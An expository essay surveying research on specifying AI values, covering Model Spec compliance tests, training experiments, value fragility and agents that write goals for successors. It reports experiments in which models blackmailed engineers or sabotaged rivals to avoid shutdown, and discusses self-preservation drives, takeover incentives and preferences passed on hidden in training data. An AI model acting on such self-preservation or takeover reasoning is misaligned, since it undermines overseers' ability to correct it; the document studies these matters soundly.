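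The five OpenAI models are a better test, because OpenAI trained them all to follow the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with it, and took the majority verdict. In 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, the judges faulted all five answers. This rose to 5.1 per cent where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and to 9.7 per cent where they disagreed most. Five quite different answers may all fail because no answer could satisfy every principle. For example, a request for risky technical information might come from a legitimate researcher, so refusing would violate "assume best intentions", but complying would violate the rules about harm.

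A document can also fail to distinguish between acceptable answers. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested legal ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives. The judges rated all these answers as equally compliant, though most people in danger would find the answers with suggestions far more useful.

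The models used as judges often disagreed about what the document required. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 per cent, o3 with 35.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of answers; at these rates, they would agree on slightly more than half by chance. In one case, a model wrote a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parents had asked. o3 passed the course because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet faulted it as inaccurate because it omitted well-established theories.

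Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more examples where judges disagree. That should help with any particular dispute. But 3,307 values form almost 5.5 million pairs, and many pairs can conflict in more than one way, so a document can't include a clause for each conflict. The model has to extend what the document says to the conflicts it doesn't cover.

### Text, examples or both

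Whether a model extends a statement of values to new situations seems to depend on how developers use the statement in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure in which Claude models in fictional dilemmas sabotaged rival research or blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also explained its conduct in terms of ethics and its own values.

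Both sets of examples showed the same good conduct, but an example without reasons is consistent with many policies. A model might learn from it to respect the engineer, or only to ignore compromising emails in similar scenarios. A stated reason rules out some of the narrower lessons, much as an explanation of why people wanted smiles would have helped Yudkowsky's smile-recognising machine. The explained examples probably differed in other ways too, since the researchers produced them by giving extra instructions to the model that wrote them.

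In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the assistant, which faced no dilemma itself, gave careful answers in line with the constitution. Training on this dataset improved the model as much as the explained examples had, with a small fraction of the text, and the model also did better on a broader test of conduct. Much of the effect came from the final step, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant section of the constitution and revised it. The rate of misconduct was about 1 per cent with this step and 19 per cent without it.

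This dataset had three million tokens, far more than the constitution, but most of them added little to the description length because rerunning the same model would reproduce them. The extra text reflects an earlier Claude model's understanding of the constitution, which therefore affects later Claude models.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They conclude that combining principles with examples works best. The evidence comes from a company studying its own models, and other researchers have had less success with text.

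OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one on 230,000 fictional documents in which AI systems choose well, another on documents in which they choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then had further training in mathematics and coding, but none in safety. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which they acted as agents. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on stories of bad conduct did better than the one trained on stories of good conduct. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the documents portrayed AI systems in general instead of explaining a constitution, and no training on examples of good conduct followed. But they suggest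 that reading about good behaviour has little effect by itself.

Training on examples can sometimes work well without such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including some in fields the training didn't cover. Varied scenarios may therefore teach a model a general lesson that thousands of examples of one kind of dilemma do not.

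### Rules without examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated text from examples more cleanly by inventing a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A "Charter" requires the clerk to ignore price and choose the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, breaking ties by longest wait and then by further rules. A clerk that only maximizes profit picks the cheapest crew.

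The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the clerk could have been following the Charter or minimising cost. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the Charter. In conversation, the model endorsed the Charter about as readily as before.

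The 164 examples could have such a large effect because the other 98 per cent contain no information about which motive to follow. Every example that did distinguish between the motives favoured profit. Choosing between two motives takes only one bit of information, and 164 consistent examples are ample evidence for that choice. This is a concern for anyone who trains a model on a constitution, because a few careless ratings could be the only examples that bear on some conflict between its principles.

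In another test, all the examples followed the Charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses, while the documents covered all seven. The model followed the five illustrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent, but in a smaller model only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, the more models trained on examples of some rules, the less often they followed other rules that they had seen only in descriptions.

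Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in simple settings, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. The Charter's contents may also explain why describing a clause did so little. Few texts outside the experiment would lead a model to expect that crews with more recorded deferrals should go first, so a model can't work out two missing clauses from the other five. But people have written a great deal about what is good for humanity, and the judge in 2023 could decide almost 100,000 cases from nine short questions because it had already learned from much of that writing. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. If it is right, though, the assistant's paragraph will be far better at conveying values its reader already expects than values particular to the assistant's users, such as whom they would want told about a teenager who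 has stopped eating lunch.

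## What strong optimisation does to values left out of the goal

Suppose the engineers' paragraph doesn't mention keeping confidences. They could estimate how many bits are missing, but they couldn't work out from that how much harm the omission will do. A system that answers one question at a time may keep most secrets anyway, because few ordinary ways of helping people involve revealing them. A far more capable system, told to make a whole city as healthy as possible, could prevent a lot of illness by reading everyone's messages and alerting their families, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

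Human values are *fragile* if, under strong optimisation, a small error or omission in specifying them destroys most of the outcome's value. They could be complex without being fragile, for example if a description that was 95 per cent complete secured 95 per cent of the value.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky made the original case for fragility in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his main example, a mind with nearly all human values lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. A third values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody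 is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether this last case is possible.

An intelligent mind need not develop boredom, because the usefulness of trying new things justifies only a limited amount of exploration. An agent that wants the best experience will try alternatives until further search is no longer useful, then repeat the best one it has found. Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and a mind built differently would have no reason to acquire that desire.

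Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities that matter most, and writes that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with it. This is more hopeful than the rest of his case, because it suggests that a goal that got a few values right and many others wrong might still lead to a future worth having.

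Arbital illustrates fragility with an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. The loss depends on what the missing 50 bytes contain. It could be total if they contain the requirement that somebody be conscious, but would be tiny if they specify how long a good holiday lasts. An AI that learns from examples might miss the most important bytes, because if every happy life in the training data belongs to a conscious person, the data don't show whether consciousness matters.

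### Four goods and a budget of four

A small calculation shows why two omissions of the same size can have such different effects. Suppose four goods share a budget of 4, so that

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 = 4$$

and no good can fall below zero. In both of the cases below, the best allocation gives one unit to each good. An agent whose goal mentions only the first three will give each of them 4/3 and the fourth nothing.

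If the value of the outcome is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the best allocation is worth 4. The agent's allocation is worth $3\sqrt{4/3}$, or about 3.46, so it keeps 87 per cent of the value. If the value is the product of the four amounts, the best allocation is worth 1 and the agent's is worth 0. The agent's own measure, the product of the three goods it was told about, has meanwhile risen from 1 to 2.37.

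Yudkowsky's examples treat value like a mathematical product, where a single zero makes the total zero. That is plausible for consciousness, because no amount of beauty or knowledge seems to make up for having nobody to experience it. It is less plausible for a sense of humour, since a future without jokes would be poorer but its friendships and discoveries would still be worth something. Frankena's list probably contains goods of both kinds, and nobody has worked out which are which.

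Even when value is the product of the four goods, it falls to zero only if the agent can reduce the fourth good to zero. If a law that the agent can't change protects half a unit of it, the other three goods get 7/6 each and the outcome is worth 0.79.

### Goods that can keep falling

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ limits which states $s$ are feasible, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. People's utility $U$ depends on all $L$ attributes, but they give a robot a *proxy*, a substitute objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. The robot then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

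Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled. They point out that this outcome needn't be bad. In the square-root example, the loss is 13 per cent.

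Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \text{ and } U(s) \geq u\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. The theorem also works in reverse. If the set is not compact for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise fully without utility staying below that level.

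A third version of the four goods meets these conditions. The fourth good can now fall below zero, and each unit below zero frees a unit for the others. Value is still a sum of square roots, except that each unit below zero subtracts one from it. When the fourth good is at −8, the others have 4 units each and the total value is $6 - 8 = -2$. At −71, they have 25 each and the total is $15 - 71 = -56$. The total can fall without limit because the harm grows in proportion to the units taken from the fourth good, while the gains grow only with the square root of the units the others receive.

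Diminishing returns are essential here. If value were $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, the agent could move 71 units from one good to the others without reducing the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. Their theorem applies, for example, when attributes contribute separately to utility and resource use, each unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

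"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is by far the hardest to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it raises revenue and engagement equally, the total first climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5, and anyone who watched only this stage would conclude that the proxy was working. The total then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

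The loss in this example stops at 14.1, because a negative number also has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Whether real losses have a limit depends on what is being lost. A loss of knowledge ends when no knowledge is left, but suffering can keep increasing as long as there are resources to create more of it.

### Values that scale with resources

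Wei Dai raises the possibility that most omissions would hardly matter in a very rich future. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he imagines an alien with ordinary human values and one extra desire, far stronger than the rest, to fill the universe with matter arranged for pleasure. As long as the alien can't act on that desire, it is hard to tell from a human. But if it passed all its values to a superintelligence, the resulting universe would be simple.

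People may be somewhat like this alien. A galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most of our desires, and perhaps only a few would benefit from more. Suppose three goods can each contribute at most 10 to the total, while a fourth contributes the square root of the resources spent on it. With four million units, the fourth is worth 2,000, so a goal that omits the other three keeps at least 98 per cent of the value. Dai suggests that we could get almost everything we want from a superintelligence by giving it only the few values that keep benefiting from more resources, and that we could perhaps even write those down by hand.

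Dai acknowledges that his argument's main weakness is its assumption that values add together. If a value that doesn't scale multiplies one that does, the goal must include both. A galaxy full of art may be worth nothing without anyone to appreciate it, even though appreciation needs few resources. Even if values do add, a goal that left out the fourth good in the example would keep at most 30 of about 2,030, or 1.5 per cent of the value. Dai is unsure whether only a few human values scale, and using the shortcut requires knowing which ones do.

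Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that value is more like a product than a sum. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of that value. They consider a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy, free people, no war, little animal suffering and a restored natural world, and argue that even this could fall far short. If value grows with the number of good lives, a civilisation that stays in one solar system misses nearly all the value that a galaxy could hold. If people create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as property, the loss could outweigh all the human happiness.

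On this view, a future can fail even if it leaves nothing out. If ten factors multiply and each reaches 90 per cent of its best level, the product is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, which is too low to count as mostly great. The average across the factors is still 90 per cent, so it does not show the shortfall.

Two features of the argument limit how much it supports Yudkowsky. First, many of the flaws are flaws only on certain moral theories. For example, a large population of modestly happy people might be ideal on a theory that adds up well-being, but terrible on one that counts only well-being above a high threshold. So part of what looks like fragility is uncertainty about what is good. Second, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare each future with the best feasible one. They accept that a future with a small share of the best one's value could be wonderful in absolute terms, whereas Yudkowsky's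 future of endless repetition is bad by any comparison.

They define value by gambles, so a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed future with less than half the best one's value. They acknowledge that this is unintuitive. Anyone who would refuse to stake a common-sense utopia on such a toss must either think the utopia has more than half of the possible value or reject this way of measuring value.

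### Missing terms and wrong weights

Katja Grace doubts that small errors in specifying human values are usually fatal. The standard examples leave out a whole value, such as boredom or consciousness, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. People make such mistakes when they write descriptions by hand. A system that learns faces from examples may get proportions slightly wrong, but it rarely leaves out the nostrils. Grace expects a learned model of human values to have similarly mild errors.

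The example of the four goods supports her point about the difference between the two kinds of error, even when value is a product. Suppose the agent gives the fourth good half its proper weight and so maximises $x_1 x_2 x_3 \sqrt{x_4}$. It will spend 0.57 on the fourth good and 1.14 on each of the others, and the outcome will achieve 85 per cent of the best possible value. With a tenth of the proper weight, the outcome achieves 28 per cent, and with a hundredth, 3 per cent. Leaving the good out is the extreme case of underweighting it, and moderate underweighting does much less damage.

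There is also a general guarantee. Suppose a proxy $\hat{U}$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility $U$ for every possible outcome. Let $\hat{x}$ be the outcome that the proxy ranks highest and $x^*$ the one that is really best. Then

$$U(\hat{x}) \geq \hat{U}(\hat{x}) - \epsilon \geq \hat{U}(x^*) - \epsilon \geq U(x^*) - 2\epsilon$$

so even perfect optimisation of the proxy loses at most $2\epsilon$. The guarantee requires the proxy to be accurate for every outcome, though, including outcomes unlike anything in the training data.

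Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, says the best general argument he has found for fragility depends on that condition failing. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the true one among familiar outcomes. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, and somewhere in it the two functions stop agreeing. Beyond that point, a very high score on the wrong function is no evidence of value, and we should expect the winning outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down.

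The comparison with faces has the same gap. A program that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, so its pictures look right. But a program that searches all possible images for the one a face detector scores highest may return something no person would recognise as a face, because detectors have flaws and the highest score may come from one of them. Grace's reasoning applies better to an AI that imitates good conduct than to one that searches for whatever its model of goodness rates highest. John Wentworth replied to her that two concepts that seem close to us may be far apart in a network's representation, so "a small error" has no clear meaning until we specify how to measure distance.

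An error in the reward for a single state can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent that can pursue a final goal or stay at a state that is useful only as a means to it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that reaching the final goal gives a reward of 1,000 but commits the agent to a cycle of 1,000 steps, so the best policy averages 1 per step. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives 50 for each step spent at the intermediate state. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward will stay there forever. The error is only a twentieth of the largest reward, but it is fifty times the best policy's average. The guarantee that the agent loses at most twice the largest error per step still holds, but it doesn't help here because it allows a loss of 100 per step, and the agent can lose only 1.

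### What fragility depends on

Alex Turner, reviewing the discussion that followed Grace's objection, argues that much of it was at cross-purposes. He treats fragility as a measure of how much the value of the final outcome changes when somebody changes the motivations of those who shape the future. This depends on which changes we consider and on what happens afterwards. Two people can agree about the size of an error and still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a single system that takes over quickly and maximises a fixed function, while the other imagines many systems that grow slowly under laws and supervision. Turner adds that the original claim wasn't specifically about AI, since any future has to come from somebody or something that steers it towards what people want.

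If any error in specifying values made the future worthless, differences between people's values would do the same. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with happiness that has no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures are worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might also consider each other's ideal futures worthless. Carlsmith expects that many people, given total control, would produce futures far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, the general argument for fragility is too strong, and differences between human values could help show which errors are tolerable.

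In a later essay he separates several claims that people call fragility. One is that optimising hard for one set of values produces little of value by the standards of a slightly different set. Another is that small differences in psychology lead people to different values after reflection. Either could be true without the other. For example, a wide range of people might converge on the same values even if small differences in final values were disastrous. A prediction about AI also requires the claim that powerful agents will optimise to extremes, which doesn't follow from their intelligence.

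He also finds exceptions to the first claim. Someone whose goal is "make at least one paperclip" would be fully satisfied with the future produced by the similar goal "make as many paperclips as possible". A person who cares only about preventing suffering would object little to most random arrangements of matter, because they contain no suffering. An agent that cares even slightly about what others want may leave them enough for a good life, if their wants are modest.

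It is less clear whether dividing power among many agents would help. If each had slightly wrong values and controlled its own share of the universe, one region might be filled with paperclips and another with staples. But today, laws and customs protect a selfish person's house and savings, even though billions of other people don't share that person's goals. A future with many powerful agents could be tolerable if it kept similar rules.

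Fragility could also make conflict more likely. If a human-run future looks nearly worthless to an AI with slightly different values, the AI has more reason to risk trying to seize control. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power could reduce that incentive. But he doesn't think the usual argument for expecting a takeover requires fragility, because an AI might take over for a one per cent improvement if doing so were very easy.

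### Weaker optimisation and continued correction

One way to limit the damage from a wrong goal is to optimise less. A *quantilizer*, which Turner mentions as an example of a mild optimiser, picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent of the plans that a careful person might follow, instead of taking the plan with the highest score. If one in a million of all the plans that a careful person might follow is disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one, however high those plans score. The Outcome Pump gave the same protection at a weak setting, when a fire crew would probably have carried out the rescue. However, the quantilizer rarely finds an exceptionally good plan, and its risks accumulate. Over 10,000 independent choices at the maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent.

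Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other measures help. One is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, which makes any gain on a suitable proxy a real gain. Suppose value is the product of the four goods, which start at 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for a value of 0.31. A robot that optimises the first three and leaves the fourth alone raises this to 0.79 instead of reducing it to zero. This is difficult in practice because the robot must avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

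The other measure is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice then is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the attributes in the proxy. If people put the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The robot must be slow enough for people to choose again before it has moved too far.

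If both assumptions hold, revising the proxy leads to the best possible outcome, even though no proxy mentions more than two attributes. At each step people name the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot trades one against the other and leaves the rest alone. In the example, it first evens out the 2.5 and one of the 0.5s to 1.5 each. After two more such steps every good is at 1, and the value has risen from 0.31 to 0.56, then 0.75 and finally 1. A complete specification is therefore unnecessary if somebody keeps supplying the missing information. But people have to know which good is scarcest at each step, and the robot mustn't interfere with their changes. Arbital likewise concludes that fragile values call for a way to recover from errors, and that an intelligent system would need to want people to be able to correct it.

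Grace thinks the outcome therefore depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. The world already contains companies, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure push back against them. She sees no clear reason to expect that people can't correct AI systems fast enough, though she regards this as an empirical question that has had little analysis.

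An error is more serious, and harder to correct in time, when it removes a value that people use to judge outcomes. If the health system starts revealing secrets, people will complain within days, and the engineers can add a clause about confidentiality. They can't make the secrets private again, but they can prevent further harm. If a system instead gradually changed what people wanted until they no longer minded repetition, nobody would report a fault. Yudkowsky warns in *Value is Fragile* that once the values themselves are gone, nothing remains that would want them back.

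## Agents that write goals for their successors

Engineers asked the assistant to state its goal in one paragraph. A more capable system might write such a paragraph unprompted, before changing its own code or designing its successor. The successor may lack whatever the paragraph omits, and the old system may no longer be running to notice the omission.

### Why a system would write its goal down

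Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) makes the best-known argument for expecting this. Omohundro, a computer scientist, claims that a system able to improve itself will face pressure to work out exactly what its goals are and express them as a utility function.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that a self-improving system will need to make its goals explicit. The system benefits from better algorithms for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals does harm for just as long, judged by its current goals. So before changing anything, the system will study itself to work out what its goals are, since its makers may have left them "buried" in an algorithm. It can also predict that later versions will want to modify themselves, so it has to make its present goals clear if those changes are to serve them.

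When goals conflict, the system also needs weights. A robot that values both chess and draughts has to know how much draughts is worth a given amount of chess, and a utility function records this. Omohundro adds that competitors penalise only the inconsistencies they are currently exploiting, while a system that can inspect itself would also look for ones nobody has exploited yet.

Under the theorem he relies on, a consistent agent behaves as if it maximised a utility function, but it need not store one. A trained network could avoid every losing trade without containing a written goal. The case for writing the goal down therefore rests on the need to check future versions of the agent against something. That need is a reason to make the goal explicit, but the goal could still be long enough to fill a library, as long as the system could consult it.

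In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. It doesn't cover subgoals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it learns something relevant. Software can switch bodies and duplicate itself, so Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than keeping any particular machine running. Such an agent could preserve its goals without writing them down, by copying its weights exactly.

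Agents can have other reasons to prefer short goals. Omohundro and Bostrom both note that an agent may delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. The storage needed is probably too small for this to matter, since fifty thousand rated choices and the requests behind them fit in under two megabytes, and Omohundro considers the case unlikely. Bostrom also notes that an agent may adopt a goal that others can verify, so that they will trust it to keep its bargains, and this reason seems more important. A trading partner or a developer can read a page of principles but not a billion weights, so an agent that wants approval for its successor has a reason to keep the goal readable.

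### Proving what a successor will do

Some researchers have modeled self-modifying agents mathematically as systems that build a successor only after proving that it will serve their goal. The proof has to contain a formula for the goal, so these agents must state their values explicitly.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such proofs. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$ and takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict what a cleverer system will think of. It therefore has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe:

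$$\text{Prov}_T(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ states that a particular action is safe. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for those statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove. The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Later researchers have looked for ways to replace proof with well-founded confidence.

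Nobody can currently prove anything like this about the conduct of a large language model. An agent that insisted on proof might never build a successor, and a rival that relied on ordinary testing would overtake it. A successor can share its predecessor's goals even if nobody has proved that it does or stated the goals, as children often share their parents' values. But the goals have to be stated before anyone can check that the successor shares them.

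### Bargaining among many values

Omohundro's system has goals that it only needs to clarify. In shard theory, an agent has many learned influences on its decisions, and its choice of successor depends on how they balance at the time. An influence in favour of keeping secrets would count against a successor that gossips. The agent might compromise on a successor that is stricter about secrets but less gentle. Some people are optimistic about this because a system that had learned several good values would have several reasons to protect them.

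This protection depends on each value being active while the assistant writes its successor's goals. The assistant's reluctance to reveal secrets developed in conversations with people who confided in it, so it may have little influence while the assistant is drafting a design document. A reflective agent could correct for this by imagining how each draft would handle such conversations, but only if it thought of them.

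An assistant writing goals for its successor might also have trouble identifying what to protect. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is not a single concept, plan or part of the brain. In its example, someone meets an old friend and feels a warmth that may soon fade, because nothing draws the two back into their old habits together. If the assistant's values are spread out in the same way, a design that preserves only the warmth, or only the word "friendship", won't bring back the rest of the value.

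The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Value systematization* (2023) that negotiations between shards can produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. A commenter on the essay describes how an agent might delete a value that other values always outweigh, which would save some computation without changing any decision. Suppose the assistant cares slightly about the privacy of the dead, but every relative who has asked about a dead person had a good reason that outweighed this concern. Deleting the value would have changed none of those conversations. But if a successor without that value runs a hospital archive and a newspaper asks for a dead patient's file, having it might have changed the successor's decision.

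### Values as cases of a simpler value

Ngo defines value systematization as the process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, in which people with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about welfare and see honesty and fairness as ways to promote it. Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, which means keeping one's existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity far more weight than most people do. Someone who extends their concern from family to strangers has also systematized a value, but has given up less of what they cared about before.

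An AI system could do the same with the values it learns in training. Ngo suggests that a wish to appear trustworthy and to form emotional bonds with people might become a wish for influence over them. Human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might become benevolence towards everyone. Neural network training already tends to favour simple solutions, and some methods could strengthen this tendency. For example, if developers rewarded a model for accurately describing its intentions before each task, training would favour intentions that were quick to describe. The model could then develop a preference for short goals even if it never decided to write one down.

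How simple a goal is depends on the concepts a system already has, as in conditional description length. "Human flourishing" may be nearly as simple as "power" for a system that understands people, so Ngo doubts that systematization would end in a universe full of tiny, meaningless shapes. He also expects early AI systems to be more conservative than humans, because human brains are much more limited in size and data. He accepts that the whole account is speculative.

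Merging some of an agent's values can make the remaining ones more likely to be dropped. Suppose an agent has ten values that each take 1,000 bits to describe, and it replaces nine of them with one broad value that takes 1,500 bits. The tenth value's share of the total description rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If the agent or its training favours short descriptions, the tenth value is now the obvious next one to drop.

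### Loss or improvement

Suppose the assistant notices that it keeps confidences, breaks bad news gently and avoids alarming people, and decides that these are all ways to spare people distress. A dying man had told it that he never forgave his brother, and after the funeral the brother asks what the man said. The assistant would have kindly declined to answer, but a successor that cared only about sparing people distress might tell the brother that he was forgiven.

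This is a loss when judged by the assistant's original values. The successor would approve of its own answer, but its approval is no evidence of improvement because it would be judging by the new value. Ngo gives the similar example of someone who strongly values honesty, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

One commenter asks why an agent would make such a change, since an agent that really has several final values could use a simple one for quick calculations and keep checking the results against the originals. Ngo replies that the originals are often underdefined. When someone has two conflicting rules and no way to decide between them, a broader value can supply an answer without overriding one they already had. He compares this with biology, where Darwin's theory showed that the older idea of organisms being "well-fitted" to their environments had been too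 vague. Another commenter thinks an agent could instead add a special case for each conflict, as chess players learn exceptions to their starting rules. Adding these cases would make the description of its values longer.

The exchange suggests that before an agent changes anything, it could look for cases in which the old values and the new one give different answers. If it had no settled view of a case, the new answer may be an improvement. If it did, it can ask whether it has learned anything that is a good reason to change its mind. But in an open-ended world the agent can review only the cases it thinks of, and it might not think of the conversation after the funeral.

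### Four ways to pass a value on

An agent doesn't have to write its values down to pass them on.

| Route | What it preserves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Every disposition, including flaws and dispositions nobody has tested | The same architecture, and little further training |
| Training the successor on one's judgements | Whatever the chosen cases reveal | Well-chosen cases, and a learner that generalises in a similar way |
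| Writing a specification | Whatever the text states or its reader can infer | Words for the value, and a reader with the right background |
| Telling the successor to consult or imitate its predecessor | Whatever the predecessor can judge | A working predecessor or an accurate model of it, and full descriptions of each case |

A teenager might confide to an assistant that she has stopped eating lunch. The assistant would keep her secret and encourage her to tell somebody herself. But if she also takes insulin, missing meals could make her collapse, so the assistant would insist that an adult must know that day.

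A copy with the same weights treats both situations as the original did, even if nobody knows which weights are responsible. It also keeps the assistant's habit of flattering people about weak business plans. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) says that a system with copies will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. There is little reason to doubt an exact copy at first, but the two may diverge as they learn different things. A copy is also no more capable than the original, so an agent that wants a better successor has to change something.

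Training on judgements works with any successor that can read the cases. The assistant could answer 10,000 invented requests and train its successor on the answers. If none of the requests or answers mentions insulin, the successor has to infer the exception from what it knows about diabetes and from how the assistant handled other medical risks. Errors can also accumulate across generations. If each generation reproduces 99 per cent of its predecessor's verdicts and the mistakes are independent and rarely cancel out, the tenth successor will agree with the original about 90 per cent of the time.

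The written rule "keep confidences unless somebody is in danger" is probably enough for the insulin case if the successor knows some medicine. It gives little guidance in the other case, where the assistant weighed the girl's trust against a slower and less certain harm. The words can pass unchanged through any number of generations, but each generation may interpret them differently, as the models in Clifford and colleagues' experiments did. However, people can read a specification and correct it.

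The instruction "Do what your predecessor would have done" has only 40 characters because it relies on the predecessor for the rest of the goal. Suppose the successor asks its predecessor for advice about a girl who takes insulin and has stopped eating lunch. The predecessor will give the right advice if it is told about the insulin, but if the successor leaves that out, the advice will be wrong and perhaps neither system will notice. The successor therefore has to know which facts its predecessor would care about, which is part of what the instruction was supposed to save it from learning. It may also face choices that its predecessor can't understand. If the successor imitates its predecessor instead of consulting it, the predecessor no longer has to be running, but any mistakes in the successor's picture of it will lead the successor to act wrongly.

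### Preferences hidden in numbers

Training on a predecessor's outputs may pass on more than the outputs appear to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*. They told one model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model's training data didn't include the instruction about owls, but the model often named the owl as its favourite animal.

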